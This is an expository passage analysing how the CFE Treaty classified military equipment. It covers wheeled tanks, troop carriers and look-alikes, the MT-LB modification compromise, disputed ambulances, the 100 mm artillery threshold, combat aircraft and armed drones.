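NATO also had a reason to prefer that Italy count the Centauro as a tank. The Italian army received the last of its 400 Centauros in late 1996, according to Army Guide, an online catalog of military vehicles. They would have used 2 percent of NATO's ceiling of 20,000 tanks, but more than a quarter of its ceiling of 1,500 heavy armament combat vehicles. Spain later took delivery of another 84, which would have brought the latter share to nearly a third. Counting Centauros as tanks had a drawback for Italy, because each one took up a place in its national share of the tank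 ceiling. But if the army was retiring M47s at the same time, Italy could probably accept that.

Janes, a defense publisher, calls the Centauro's successor, the Centauro II, a fire support vehicle and reports that Italy has ordered 150. The Italian Ministry of Defence's *Nuova Blindo Centauro (EI)* (2024) describes the new model as intended mainly for reconnaissance and compares its 120 mm gun to that of a modern main battle tank. Under the treaty's test, the gun and the wheels would matter more than the stated purpose, but Italy no longer has to apply that test because it has suspended the treaty, along with the other NATO members.

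Italy showed the Centauro II to foreign officers under the Vienna Document, a separate European agreement that covers exchanges of military information but sets no weapons ceilings. The Spanish Defence Staff (2026) reports that 31 delegates from 17 countries attended the demonstrations of new equipment in southern Italy. Italy notified all the participating states except Russia and Belarus.

### A smaller but more capable gun

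The Centauro was a fairly easy case because it exceeded every numerical threshold and its owner had agreed to the outcome in advance. The White House's 1991 example, a new vehicle with a gun of less than 75 mm, was harder because it might still count as a tank under the general description.

The concern behind the example was reasonable, because caliber is only the width of the barrel, and a gun's ability to pierce armor also depends on the speed and design of its ammunition. The M-24's World War II gun met the 75 mm threshold exactly, while a modern 60 mm gun that could pierce thicker armor would not. According to FAS, a 60 mm cannon was one option for a troop-carrying version of the Centauro. That version would have been an infantry fighting vehicle in any case, because it carried seven soldiers, but a designer could have put the same gun on a vehicle that carried no troops.

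The rest of the treaty, however, fits poorly with the American reading. The clause on wheeled tanks requires a new vehicle to meet all the other criteria, including the 75 mm gun. If the general description prevailed for tracked vehicles, a tracked vehicle with a 60 mm gun could be a tank while a wheeled one with the same gun could not. The negotiators had no obvious reason to want that. The two parts were also cumulative in NATO's draft from early 1990, so future vehicles above its weight thresholds would count as tanks only if they met the general criteria too.

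The lists of armored combat vehicles, whose definition the White House also read hierarchically, support the same conclusion. The Soviet BRDM-2, a wheeled scout car that Warsaw Pact armies had in large numbers, fits the broad description because it is armored, self-propelled and able to cross country. But it carries neither an infantry squad nor a large gun, so it belongs to none of the three subcategories, and the protocol does not list it. In that case, at least, the negotiators applied the specific definitions rather than the broad one.

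The need for consensus further weakened the American view, because the owner of the new vehicle had the most to lose from agreeing. A vehicle with a 60 mm gun and no room for troops was too lightly armed to count as either a tank or a heavy armament combat vehicle. If the narrow reading held, it would not count against any ceiling, so its owner could build as many as it could afford and would have to give up this advantage voluntarily. The other states might have best applied pressure by threatening to build similar vehicles themselves.

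Russia eventually fielded a vehicle close to the American example. The BMPT Terminator uses a tank chassis, weighs more than 40 tons, carries no infantry squad and is meant to fight alongside tanks. Its guns are only 30 mm, and it relies on guided missiles to destroy armored vehicles. Even the general description might not have covered it, because it requires firepower mainly from a high-velocity gun. The Russian army received its first Terminators about ten years after Russia suspended the treaty, so the other parties had no practical way to test whether the treaty covered them.

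## Troop carriers, look-alikes and the MT-LB

An inspector could usually classify a tank from the outside, but the classification of a lighter armored vehicle often depended on whether it had room in the back for an infantry squad.

The treaty had two classes of troop carrier: armored personnel carriers, which mostly take soldiers to the fighting, and armored infantry fighting vehicles, which also take part in it. In its analysis of Article II, which the White House sent to the Senate, the State Department described a personnel carrier as a vehicle designed and equipped to transport a combat infantry squad, with a weapon that was "as a rule" smaller than 20 mm. An infantry fighting vehicle also carried a squad, but it had a cannon of at least 20 mm and sometimes an antitank missile launcher, and the soldiers could normally fire from inside it.

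That difference probably explains why infantry fighting vehicles and heavy armament combat vehicles shared an extra limit of 18,000, while personnel carriers had no limit of their own. A group with 18,000 of those vehicles could also have 12,000 personnel carriers, and a group with none could have 30,000. If an army replaced a carrier's machine gun with a 20 mm cannon, its total stayed the same, but the vehicle now counted toward the 18,000 limit.

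A state that claimed to be within its overall limits could still exceed the smaller allowance. Armenia was more than 30 vehicles over its national share until August 2000, when it announced that it had moved almost 60 infantry fighting vehicles to its internal security forces, which came under separate rules. The figures are from the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control Agreements and Nonproliferation Agreements*, a report to Congress covering 2001.

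The 20 mm threshold caused few problems, because few vehicles had guns just below it. Most personnel carriers had machine guns of 7.62, 12.7 or 14.5 mm, and the smallest common cannon was 20 mm. The words "as a rule" also allowed exceptions, such as a carrier with a 40 mm grenade launcher, which is wider than 20 mm but not a cannon.

The squad requirement was harder to apply, because the treaty doesn't give the number of soldiers in a squad and some vehicles had the cannon but didn't carry a squad. The American M3 Bradley, a scout version of the M2, has a 25 mm cannon but carries only two soldiers besides its crew. Its gun is too large for a look-alike and too small for a heavy armament combat vehicle, so on the definitions alone it arguably belonged to no class. The negotiators avoided the problem by listing "M2/M3 Bradley" as a single type of infantry fighting vehicle. They did the same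 with the Soviet BMP-1 and its scout version, the BRM-1.

### One chassis in three classes

The Dutch army used the YPR-765, a tracked vehicle related to the American M113, for many different jobs. The Federation of American Scientists' copy of the Protocol on Existing Types has entries for it in three classes:

| Entry | Class | Counts toward the 30,000 | Counts toward the 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
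| YPR-765 | Armored personnel carrier | Yes | No |
| YPR-765 (25mm) | Armored infantry fighting vehicle | Yes | Yes |
| YPR-765 MILAN, YPR-765 CP and five other versions | Look-alike | No | No |

"CP" means command post, and MILAN is an antitank missile, so a vehicle built to destroy tanks did not count against any ceiling.

This was deliberate. NATO's look-alikes also included M113s and British Strikers armed with antitank missiles, and several vehicles with 81 mm mortars. A look-alike could not have a "cannon or gun" of 20 mm or more, but the negotiators evidently did not regard missile launchers or mortars as guns. An 81 mm mortar was also too small to count as artillery, so neither the mortar nor the vehicle carrying it counted toward the treaty's limits.

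Most of the Warsaw Pact's entries were command, radio and repair vehicles. The exception for look-alikes let both sides keep their support vehicles, but it also let NATO keep a good deal of uncounted firepower. That made it harder for NATO to object when the Soviet Union wanted its own exception.

### Look-alikes and ambulances

By definition, a look-alike shared a troop carrier's chassis and resembled it from the outside, so the two were difficult to tell apart. For this reason, states had to report their look-alikes and open them to inspection, and the protocol required interior photographs.

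For troop carriers and look-alikes, states had to give in writing the type, the national designation and the kind and caliber of any weapon, but not the number of seats. The interior photograph was the only evidence the protocol required of whether a look-alike could carry a squad.

But the photograph showed only one example of each version, so an inspector had to look inside the other vehicles to check whether they matched it.

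Ambulances were outside this system because the 1949 Geneva Convention on wounded and sick soldiers gives them a special status. States did not have to report them or supply photographs. The negotiators may have felt that protected medical vehicles did not belong in an inventory of military equipment.

But Article II does not define an ambulance, and the rule that a look-alike must lack room for a squad did not apply to ambulances. In theory, a state could take a carrier out of the count by painting a red cross on it and leaving the seats in. The exemption covered only ambulances of the personnel carrier class, so a state could not use it for a vehicle with a 30 mm cannon.

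### The compromise over the MT-LB

The largest dispute over troop carriers concerned the MT-LB, a lightly armored tracked vehicle. The tractor factory in Kharkiv, Ukraine, began building it in the early 1970s, and its armor is no more than 10 mm thick, according to the military newsletter Trench Art. "MT" stands for "multipurpose tractor" in Russian. The standard version has a 7.62 mm machine gun in a small turret.

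Eastern European armies used the MT-LB as a personnel carrier. The Soviet army also did so in the north, where the vehicle moved well over snow and ice, but it used most of its MT-LBs to tow antitank guns, which the treaty did not limit. Moscow insisted during the negotiations that the treaty should not cover the MT-LB at all. That would have exempted more than 10,000 armored vehicles, many of them able to carry infantry, from the reporting and inspection rules as well as the ceilings.

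The NATO states eventually accepted a Soviet proposal to modify the gun tractors so that they could not carry a squad. In return, the Soviet Union agreed to count every MT-LB that it did not modify. A footnote to the list of personnel carriers required the owner to remove the squad's seats on the left side and weld ammunition racks to the side and floor at six or more points. The vehicle then became a look-alike called the MT-LB-AT. States had 40 months from the treaty's entry into force to do the work.

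The Soviet Union reported having 10,200 MT-LBs when it signed the treaty, of which only 1,300 were unmodified. Those 1,300 counted as personnel carriers, and the other 8,900, or 87 percent of the total, did not. If all 10,200 had counted, they would have taken up about half of the 20,000 armored combat vehicles that any single state could have.

The footnote allowed more than three years to modify the vehicles, yet the Soviet Union reported 8,900 as already modified on the day of the signing. The procedure may simply have described how the army already fitted out many of its gun tractors, with ammunition on one side and the gun's crew on the other. If so, the compromise required very little change from Moscow. Alternatively, workshops may have hurried to finish the job, or the report may have overstated the number.

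Moscow had a good reason to want the vehicles modified before the signing, because an MT-LB modified by then never became part of the Soviet reduction liability. An MT-LB modified later was part of that liability, but its owner could count the modification as a reduction, since Article VIII permitted modification under the footnote as a reduction method.

### How reversible the change was

The modification was mild compared with cutting up a tank. The MT-LB kept its engine, armor, tracks and machine gun, and could keep the seats on the right. Commonly published figures give it room for 11 passengers, so a modified one could perhaps still have carried five or six. The treaty never gave the size of a squad, so the negotiators in effect agreed that the remaining space was too small for one.

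To reverse the change, a workshop had to cut the welds, take out the racks and put the seats back. The footnote did not require the owner to destroy the seats. A trained crew could probably have converted one vehicle back in a day or so, but converting thousands would have taken a large, organized effort and thousands of sets of seats.

With the rear doors open, an inspector could have checked the main requirements without tools. The left side was supposed to have racks instead of seats, with at least six welds on the racks. The inspector could not have told whether the missing seats were stored nearby, and might not have been able to judge the welds' strength.

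The footnote also allowed states to do the work away from reduction sites, the declared places where other parties had the right to watch weapons being destroyed or converted. Those parties might therefore see only the finished vehicles, and only when they inspected the units that held them. Each state had to accept only a limited number of these inspections, equal to between 10 and 20 percent of its "objects of verification" (its declared units and facilities), depending on the period.

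Inspections could still uncover a poor modification. Inspections in 1999 and 2000 raised questions about Azerbaijan's holdings, including a group of MT-LBs that it had not modified properly. Azerbaijani officials replied that the defense ministry had since corrected them. The U.S. Department of State found this plausible, but no later inspection had confirmed it. The 40 months had ended years earlier, but the American complaint was about the vehicles' condition, not the date of the work.

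The compromise was reasonable despite these weaknesses. A thinly armored tractor with a machine gun was a poor vehicle for leading an attack. American officials also judged that the modification was as effective at removing the MT-LB's ability to carry troops as the changes to many of NATO's own look-alikes. Without the compromise, NATO would have had to accept a treaty that ignored the MT-LB or fight over it for longer in the final months of the talks.

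In the first year of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia began taking thousands of MT-LB tractors out of long-term storage and using them in battle as improvised personnel carriers, Trench Art reports. Russia had stopped applying the treaty more than 14 years earlier. Their use as carriers is weak evidence that Russia reversed the modifications, since some of the vehicles may never have had them, and soldiers can sit on the floor or ride on the roof of a modified one. But it shows that an army short of better carriers may use a vehicle for troops whatever its official purpose.

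### Look-alikes that states stopped reporting

Most of the later disputes were about whether states reported their look-alikes at all. Russia refused to declare the MT-LBu, a larger relative of the MT-LB, and the IRM, an engineer reconnaissance vehicle classed as an infantry fighting vehicle look-alike. The Soviet Union had included both in its data when it signed the treaty, as had Russia in its first data exchange on July 17, 1992. Russia later called their inclusion a technical error.

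The United States rejected that explanation and pointed out that the protocol covered the MT-LBu. The protocol also covers the IRM, which the Federation of American Scientists' copy lists among the versions of the BMP-1. Russia might have had a better argument based on the definition, because a look-alike had to have the same chassis as a troop carrier, and the MT-LBu is bigger than the MT-LB. The American account does not record Russia making this argument. Even if the argument was right, Russia could not correct the list without the agreement of all the parties.

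It is not obvious what Russia gained by leaving out look-alikes, since they did not count toward its ceilings. One possible motive was secrecy. Armies use many of these vehicles for command, communications and electronic warfare, so the number in a unit gives some indication of how it would fight.

Armenia had stopped declaring its MT-LBus, and the United States asked about them repeatedly. An inspection in 2000 then found several at one site, and in its data for January 1, 2001, Armenia declared exactly the number that the inspectors had seen. It had declared far more before it stopped reporting them, and the declared structure of its forces had not changed much since. Armenia most likely admitted only to the vehicles that the inspectors had already found, so the inspection corrected its reporting only for that site.

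The U.S. Department of State's *Compliance with the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2011) still listed this as an unresolved problem a decade later. It also accused Russia of reporting some infantry fighting vehicles as look-alikes and later not reporting them at all. This was potentially more serious than the missing MT-LBus, because calling the vehicles look-alikes left them out of a count they belonged in, and not reporting them made them harder to find.

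In 2001, Russia sent two new versions of the MT-LB to Chechnya, neither of which was listed in the protocol. Both had stronger armor and a better engine, and both reportedly carried at least eight soldiers besides a crew of two. The Berkut's 12.7 or 14.5 mm machine gun would make it a personnel carrier, while the Kondor's 30 mm gun would make it an infantry fighting vehicle.

Under the type rule, every version of the MT-LB counted as a personnel carrier unless the look-alike list named it. The Kondor would therefore have counted toward the 30,000 limit. It would have counted toward the 18,000 limit only if the parties applied the definition or gave it a separate entry, as they had for the YPR-765 with the 25 mm cannon.

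Russia could also have argued that neither vehicle counted yet. The Russian press described them as gun tractors in the testing phase, and Article III exempted equipment that a state used exclusively for research and development. A company of 10 to 12 vehicles was undergoing military tests in Chechnya later that year. Testing vehicles in the middle of a war does not seem like using them exclusively for research, but the number was small, and the United States decided to watch the matter instead of calling it a violation.

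### Carriers with a red cross

The wording of the ambulance exemption made a dispute likely, and one followed. Russia left more than 180 armored combat vehicles out of its July 1997 data by marking them as ambulances, according to Boese's *CFE Compliance Report Issued; Treaty Adaptation Talks Continue*, an article on an American compliance report to Congress. The report concluded that the compliance problems it covered, by Russia and four other states, were not "militarily significant". Russia was within its overall limits at the time, so it did not need the exemption to meet them.

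Russia's data for January 1999 suggested that units at two or more of the suspect sites might no longer have the improperly marked vehicles. But a later American-led inspection around Sevastopol, where Russia based part of its navy, found more questionable ambulances, and the number of declared personnel carriers there had fallen by a corresponding amount. The U.S. Department of State could not tell how many of the ambulances Russia had eliminated and how many it had only moved.

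The vehicles were the best evidence against Russia. Many were BTR-70s and BTR-80s, eight-wheeled carriers with doors so small that it was almost impossible to get a stretcher inside. The only change was a red cross on the outside. Some were parked with a motorized rifle battalion's other equipment, where its personnel carriers would normally be.

Russian officials had said since September 2000 that the issue was solved. When the United States raised it again in 2001, the Russians questioned whether the cases mattered and said that their inspectors often saw more ambulances at American and German bases. The Americans answered that they objected to ambulances replacing a combat unit's troop carriers without any modification, not to the number of ambulances. The Russians replied only that they did not see a continuing problem.

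Russia's comparison would have been a fair answer to a complaint about the number of ambulances, since the treaty set no limit on them, but it did not address how medics would load patients into a BTR-80. Still, the American case relied more on common sense than on the text, because Article II does not require an ambulance to have wide doors or room for a stretcher.

Ukraine did something similar and received a milder response. In the fall of 2000 it redesignated about 150 armored combat vehicles as ambulances while moving equipment between its army and its internal security forces. Some of the vehicles seemed poorly suited to the job. A Ukrainian representative said the redesignation was a way to deal with vehicles that would otherwise have been surplus in the army's inventory.

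That was close to an admission that the purpose was to avoid the count. But Ukraine assured the United States in May 2001 that none of its units had had personnel carriers replaced with an equal number of ambulances. In August it also began notifying the other parties of how many armored ambulances certain units had. Only the adapted treaty, which was not in force, required these notifications. The United States then dropped its concern.

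The different outcomes suggest that, in practice, the United States judged an ambulance by the unit that held it and by how open the owner was. This was a sensible way to look for hidden troop carriers, but the test was not in the treaty, and Russia never accepted it. In 2011 the United States still listed the ambulances as an unresolved issue with Russia. Russia had refused all inspections since December 2007, so the other parties could no longer use the treaty to look inside the vehicles.

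## Artillery: the 100 mm threshold

Inspectors could usually classify artillery by caliber alone, whereas they sometimes had to look inside a troop carrier to classify it. The artillery category covered guns, howitzers, gun-howitzers, mortars and multiple rocket launchers of 100 mm or more. Article II describes these as systems "delivering primarily indirect fire".

The crew of a weapon firing indirectly usually cannot see the target, so they aim using a direction and distance supplied by an observer or a map. Howitzers and mortars mostly fire this way. Tank guns and antitank guns mostly fire directly, so the word "primarily" kept them out of the artillery category.

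According to Houser, the two alliances had agreed on this definition by July 1990, when they were still arguing about how much a tank had to weigh. They had more trouble agreeing on the number of weapons. NATO first proposed 16,500 pieces for each side and the Warsaw Pact 24,000, both counting only weapons in active units. Houser reported that a ceiling based on the new definition would be between 18,500 and 19,000, and somewhat higher if it included weapons in storage. The final treaty allowed each side 20,000, of which 17,000 could be in active units. The limit for active units was only 500 above NATO's first proposal, even though the agreed definition seems to have covered more weapons than NATO had first counted.

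### One ceiling for mortars and rocket launchers

Every weapon in the category counted as one piece. The table compares five of them, using rounded figures from commonly published specifications.

| Weapon | Caliber | What it fires | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B11 mortar (Soviet Union) | 120 mm | Single shells of 16 kg | 7 km |
| Light Gun (UK) | 105 mm | Single shells of 16 kg | 17 km |
| M109 howitzer (US) | 155 mm | Single shells of 43 kg | 18 km |
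| BM-21 rocket launcher (Soviet Union) | 122 mm | 40 rockets with 18 kg warheads | 20 km |
| Smerch rocket launcher (Soviet Union) | 300 mm | 12 rockets with 240 kg warheads | 70 km |

One Smerch can deliver almost three tons of warheads in under a minute, although it then takes a long time to reload. A 120 mm mortar would have to fire 180 shells to deliver the same weight, and it could only hit targets within 7 km.

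A state with too much artillery therefore had a good reason to scrap its mortars first. Suppose a state may keep 1,000 pieces and owns 900 howitzers and rocket launchers and 300 heavy mortars (the numbers are invented). It can meet its obligation by destroying 200 mortars, which removes a sixth of its artillery by count but much less of its firepower. The treaty did not prevent this. It set separate limits for the more heavily armed kinds of armored combat vehicle, but its artillery limits did not distinguish between kinds of weapon. In principle, a group of states could have held 20,000 rocket launchers and no other artillery.

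Counting mortars and rocket launchers equally was probably still the better choice. A fairer count would have required 22 governments to agree on how many mortars equal one rocket launcher. Swapping mortars for large rocket launchers would also have been expensive, and it would have left an army without the weapons that support its infantry at short range. States had to report their holdings by type every year, so the others would have seen the shift, though it wouldn't have violated the treaty.

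### What the line took in

The 100 mm threshold lay between the calibers of common infantry mortars and most field artillery. Infantry mortars were commonly 81 mm in Western armies and 82 mm in Eastern ones, and a few soldiers could carry one in pieces. Most field artillery was 105 mm or larger. The Federation of American Scientists' copy of the Protocol on Existing Types lists 107 mm and 120 mm mortars for both sides, and 122 mm rocket launchers such as the BM-21, but no 81 mm or 82 mm mortars.

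Some armies still had older 85 mm field guns, which fell in the gap and escaped the count. But for most weapons, a threshold of 90 mm would have made no difference. The White House analysis does not explain the choice of 100 mm.

A higher threshold would have mattered more. Fifteen entries in the left column, which broadly matches NATO's equipment, are 105 mm weapons, compared with one in the right column. They include the British Light Gun and the American M102, which airborne and other light forces used because they were easy to move. A threshold of 110 mm would have exempted all the 105 mm weapons, while a threshold of 105 mm would have exempted only the four entries at exactly 100 mm, all in the Warsaw Pact's column.

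The American M106 was an M113 carrying a 107 mm mortar. Because the mortar was above the 100 mm threshold, it counted as a piece of artillery, even though the vehicle was on the look-alike list. A similar M113 with an 81 mm mortar did not count at all.

A gap between common calibers is a good place for a threshold only until someone builds a weapon in that gap. Poland later developed a 98 mm mortar, the M-98, and the treaty is the most likely explanation for such an unusual caliber. A 98 mm shell is much closer in weight to a 120 mm shell than an 81 mm shell is, so an army could keep most of the benefit of a heavy mortar without counting it against the artillery ceiling. The other parties had little basis under the treaty to object, because the definition sets a numerical caliber threshold and the M-98 is below it.

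### The Soviet antitank gun

The hardest case was a Soviet antitank gun with a caliber of exactly 100 mm. According to the White House analysis, the gun could deliver indirect fire, but the negotiators left it off the list of artillery because that fire was relatively inaccurate.

The analysis calls the gun the "T-10", almost certainly a mistake for the T-12. The T-10 was a Soviet heavy tank with a 122 mm gun. The T-12 was a towed 100 mm antitank gun that entered service in 1961. It and its successor, the MT-12, were the Soviet army's main towed antitank guns until the late 1980s. The protocol lists neither gun.

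The T-12 was the replacement for an older 100 mm gun, the BS-3, which the protocol does list as artillery. The two had the same caliber, and armies used both against tanks, but they differed in other ways:

| | BS-3 | T-12 |
|---|---|---|
| Barrel | Rifled | Smooth |
| Maximum elevation | 45 degrees | 20 degrees |
| Range in indirect fire | About 20 km | About 8 km |
| Status under the treaty | Artillery | Not limited |

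Rifling is a set of spiral grooves that spins a shell and keeps it steady in flight. The T-12 had none, because its designers wanted to fire long, thin, very fast armor-piercing projectiles, which work better with fins. Its shells therefore probably scattered more at long range, and its barrel couldn't point high enough to make full use of the gun's power. These limits made the exclusion technically defensible. It was also convenient for Moscow, because the Soviet army had many of these guns. Ukraine alone still had about 500 T-12s and MT-12s in the 2010s.

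The MT-12 was designed to be towed by the MT-LB, the tractor that caused the largest dispute over troop carriers. After the Soviet army modified the tractor, neither the tractor nor the gun counted against a ceiling.

But inaccuracy doesn't explain every omission. Romania, another Warsaw Pact member, had used its own 100 mm antitank gun, the M1977, since 1975. Its rifled barrel could rise to 37 degrees, and published figures give it a range of more than 20 km with high-explosive shells, about the same as the BS-3's. The protocol doesn't list it. The negotiators may have left it out because its main job was direct fire, as the definition's general description suggests. But that reason would also explain the T-12's omission without the argument about accuracy, and the BS-3 might then have been listed only because its name included the word "field".

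The T-12's later history also weakens the argument. By the mid-1990s a 100 mm gun could no longer penetrate the front of a modern Western tank, and armies that still have T-12s now use them mostly as ordinary artillery, with high-explosive shells. In 2022 Ukrainian soldiers mounted a T-12 on an MT-LB. The gun and the vehicle might each have been outside the ceilings, but on paper the combination counted, either as a personnel carrier under the type rule or as a heavy armament combat vehicle under the definition.

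### The clause on future guns

The T-12 antitank gun was exempt because it was inaccurate at long range, and NATO worried that a state could develop an accurate antitank gun and claim the same exemption. The definition prevented this by counting any future direct-fire weapon that had "a secondary effective indirect fire capability".

The White House told the Senate that no such guns existed at the time. The Romanian M1977 may have been one, if its published range is right, but the clause would not have affected it because the gun was already in service.

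The clause gives no range or measure of accuracy for "effective". The White House's test, a capability comparable to that of artillery, is sensible but does not appear in the treaty. "Future" presumably means after the signing, but the clause leaves unclear whether an improved version of an old gun is a future system. For example, Romania later fitted an improved M1977 with an automatic fire control system. The type rule could not settle whether this gun was a future system, because the rule covers only new versions of listed types, and the protocol had never listed the M1977.

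The Soviet Sprut-B would have been a good test. It was a 125 mm antitank gun meant to replace the T-12, and it could fire high-explosive shells to about 12 km, roughly 50 percent farther than the T-12. Moscow could have argued that the gun's indirect fire was not effective, because that range is still short for a gun of its size. The Soviet D-30, a 122 mm howitzer on the artillery list, could reach about 15 km. Moscow could also have argued that the gun was not new, since production had begun in 1989, according to most accounts.

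Read literally, the clause also covers tanks. A tank gun is a large-caliber direct-fire weapon, and some tanks can also fire indirectly. The parties surely did not mean to count a new tank twice, but the treaty has no rule against it.

### Lower thresholds in the Balkans and at the United Nations

Two later agreements used the CFE definition but lowered the minimum caliber to 75 mm. This mainly added the 81 mm and 82 mm mortars that the CFE negotiators had left out.

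The first followed the Bosnian War. The 1995 Dayton peace agreement temporarily banned the former enemies from importing heavy weapons, which *Annex 1B* defined to include artillery of 75 mm and above and mortars of 81 mm and above. In June 1996 Bosnia and Herzegovina, its two constituent entities, Croatia and the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia signed a permanent agreement in Florence that limited the same five categories of weapons as the CFE Treaty. *Subregional Arms Control and Conflict Prevention in the Western Balkans* (Djokic, 2025) identifies the artillery caliber as the only difference between the Florence agreement's definitions of those categories and the CFE Treaty's.

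Djokic sees the lower threshold of 75 mm as a sign that the drafters had considered regional circumstances and the capabilities of local armed forces. The CFE Treaty was meant to prevent a surprise attack by large armored armies, and an 82 mm mortar would have contributed little to one. The Bosnian War was fought largely by infantry, often around besieged towns, where a light mortar on a hillside could do great harm. The 75 mm threshold also covered the 76 mm mountain guns that Yugoslavia had built for its own terrain.

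The second was the UN Register of Conventional Arms, to which governments voluntarily report their arms imports and exports each year. The Register began with the same 100 mm artillery threshold as the CFE Treaty. Expert groups discussed the threshold in 1994, 1997 and 2000 without agreeing to change it. In a United Nations (2003) report, another group of government experts recommended lowering it to 75 mm, and the General Assembly adopted the change later that year.

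The experts pointed out that 81 mm and 82 mm mortars had been widely used in recent conflicts, particularly in Africa. They also hoped that a more relevant Register would lead more states to report. For 2001, all 29 states in the group of Western European and similar countries had reported, but only 17 of 53 African states had. The experts also discussed a threshold as low as 35 mm, which raised the question of where artillery ended and light weapons began, but they did not recommend it.

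| Agreement | Guns and howitzers | Mortars | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFE Treaty (1990) | 100 mm | 100 mm | Ceilings, data and inspections |
| Dayton import ban (1995) | 75 mm | 81 mm | No imports for up to 180 days |
| Florence Agreement (1996) | 75 mm | 75 mm | Ceilings, data and inspections |
| UN Register, original | 100 mm | 100 mm | Voluntary reports of transfers |
| UN Register, after the 2003 change | 75 mm | 75 mm | Voluntary reports of transfers |

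A lower threshold would have been harder for the CFE parties to verify. Light mortars are numerous and easy to hide, and CFE inspectors had no automatic right to enter a building whose doors were less than two meters wide. The inspected state had to declare whether any limited weapons were inside and take steps to satisfy the inspectors about any it declared. An 81 mm mortar fits through an ordinary door, but some 120 mm mortars do too, so the 100 mm threshold reduced this problem without removing it.

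The difficulty did not arise for the Register because it has no inspections. The Florence parties did inspect one another, but their armies were small. They carried out at least 817 inspections of units and sites between 1997 and 2023, and Djokic found that all the parties had stayed well below their limits.

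## Combat aircraft, primary trainers and reclassified trainers

The treaty classified artillery mostly by caliber, but its definition of a combat aircraft contains no number. It covers any fixed-wing or variable-geometry aircraft "armed and equipped to engage targets" with guided missiles, rockets, bombs, guns or "other weapons of destruction". The White House told the Senate that the last phrase included future weapons that do not fire projectiles, so it would presumably cover lasers.

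A numerical threshold for combat aircraft would have been hard to choose. Weight does not separate them from other aircraft, because a military transport weighs far more than a fighter. Speed would not have worked either, because the treaty exempted the T-38, a supersonic American trainer, but counted the much slower A-10 ground-attack aircraft. Weapons payload would have been a more relevant measure, but it depends partly on pylons and wiring that the owner can change.

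The definition also covers any version of a combat aircraft that does another military job, such as reconnaissance or electronic warfare. The RF-4, which normally carried cameras instead of weapons, counted because it was a version of the F-4 fighter. Unarmed aircraft that were not versions of an armed one did not count. For example, the Protocol on Existing Types does not list NATO's E-3 radar aircraft, although the E-3 could direct an air battle and would have been more useful in an offensive than an old RF-4. The rule on versions was still practical, because a reconnaissance version can look much like the fighter and its owner may be able to arm it.

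### Capability or mission

NATO and the Warsaw Pact disagreed about which aircraft to count until a few weeks before the signing. *Anatomy of the CFE Treaty*, part of an official American history of the treaty's inspections, describes the dispute as being over whether to count aircraft by capability or by mission. NATO wanted to count any aircraft that could fly and deliver munitions. The Warsaw Pact wanted to leave out aircraft without an offensive mission, including interceptors, which defend against enemy aircraft, and combat aircraft used as trainers.

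NATO objected that a state could use such exemptions to hide combat aircraft legally. An air force can change an aircraft's mission without modifying the aircraft. But the Soviet concern had some basis. Soviet officials argued that their interceptors protected missile silos from Western bombers, cruise missiles and carrier-based aircraft, as Houser reported, and the treaty was not going to limit aircraft carriers.

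The draft definitions reflected these positions. The Pact's draft covered only aircraft that could attack ground targets and belonged to "front/tactical aviation", the part of an air force that supports ground troops. NATO's draft covered every permanently land-based aircraft of a type built or converted to use weapons. The table compares the positions Houser recorded in early 1990 with the final treaty.

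| | NATO | Warsaw Pact | Final treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling for each group | 4,700 | 4,700 | 6,800 |
| Ceiling for any single state | 2,820 | 3,400 | 5,150 |
| Interceptors | 500 more per group | Exempt, with a possible freeze at 1,800 | Included in the 6,800 |
| Medium bombers | Counted | Outside the draft definition | Counted |
| Combat aircraft used as trainers | Counted | Exempt | Counted, but some could leave the count |

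NATO's extra allowance for interceptors was a concession. Each alliance could have chosen which aircraft to count under it, as long as it declared an entire type or subtype. Any interceptors above 500 would have counted toward the 4,700 limit. The Pact had about 1,800 interceptors, so about 1,300 of them would have taken places that the Soviet air force wanted for other aircraft.

In September 1990, US Secretary of State James Baker said publicly that the treaty might leave out combat aircraft. He and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, then worked out a limit of 5,150 aircraft for any one state, which reflected the Soviet High Command's minimum needs. That limit was 38 percent of the two groups' combined total, compared with 33 percent for tanks. On October 15, the negotiators in Vienna agreed on a ceiling of 6,800 for each group.

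The result looks like a trade. NATO got its broad definition, and the list of combat aircraft includes Soviet interceptors such as the Su-15, MiG-31 and Tu-128. The Soviet Union had to count its interceptors, but it could keep about as many aircraft in total as the Pact's own proposal would have allowed, because the new ceiling was slightly higher than the proposal's 4,700 aircraft plus the Pact's 1,800 interceptors. It also kept its land-based naval aircraft out of the treaty's ceilings, under a separate political declaration.

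The list includes the Soviet medium bombers Tu-16, Tu-22 and Tu-22M, as NATO had wanted. It omits heavy bombers such as the Soviet Tu-95 and the American B-52, though both fit the definition, which has no exception for them. In February 1990, NATO had left open whether to include heavy bombers. The omission was probably deliberate, since the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating about heavy bombers in separate talks on strategic nuclear weapons.

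### Armed drones

The treaty's definition of combat aircraft does not mention a pilot, and neither did the two alliances' drafts. Read literally, the definition covers a fixed-wing drone armed with guided missiles, such as the American MQ-9 Reaper or the Turkish Bayraktar TB2. It would also cover an unarmed reconnaissance version of such a drone.

The argument against this reading is that the negotiators were thinking of crewed aircraft, since every type on the 1990 list had a crew. The treaty mentions drones as targets for shooting practice, and a state could meet part of its reduction liability by converting combat aircraft into these "aerial target drones", as the White House called them. That provision is weak evidence about how the treaty treats drones with missiles, because a target drone carries no weapons and its owner expects to lose it.

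The literal reading seems stronger for large drones, although Mützenich and Bieger evidently thought that the treaty needed more to cover them. Their *Wege des völkerrechtlichen Umgangs mit Kampfdrohnen* sets out steps for bringing unmanned combat aircraft into the CFE Treaty and two other agreements. The issue was also a practical one, since Azerbaijan used TB2 drones against Armenian forces in 2020 and neither country has suspended the treaty.

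The definition's lack of a numerical threshold becomes a problem for small drones. A fixed-wing drone that weighs a few kilograms and drops a grenade is an aircraft armed to engage targets, so under a literal reading it would count toward the ceiling the same as an F-16. No army had such drones in 1990, so the negotiators had no need to exclude them. A definition written today would probably need a minimum weight or payload.

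Drone Wars' *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026) distinguishes larger, reusable drones from one-way attack drones, which it says became prominent in 2023, especially in Ukraine and the Red Sea. A one-way drone flies into its target instead of launching a weapon at it. This makes it more like a cruise missile than a combat aircraft, and the treaty did not limit missiles.

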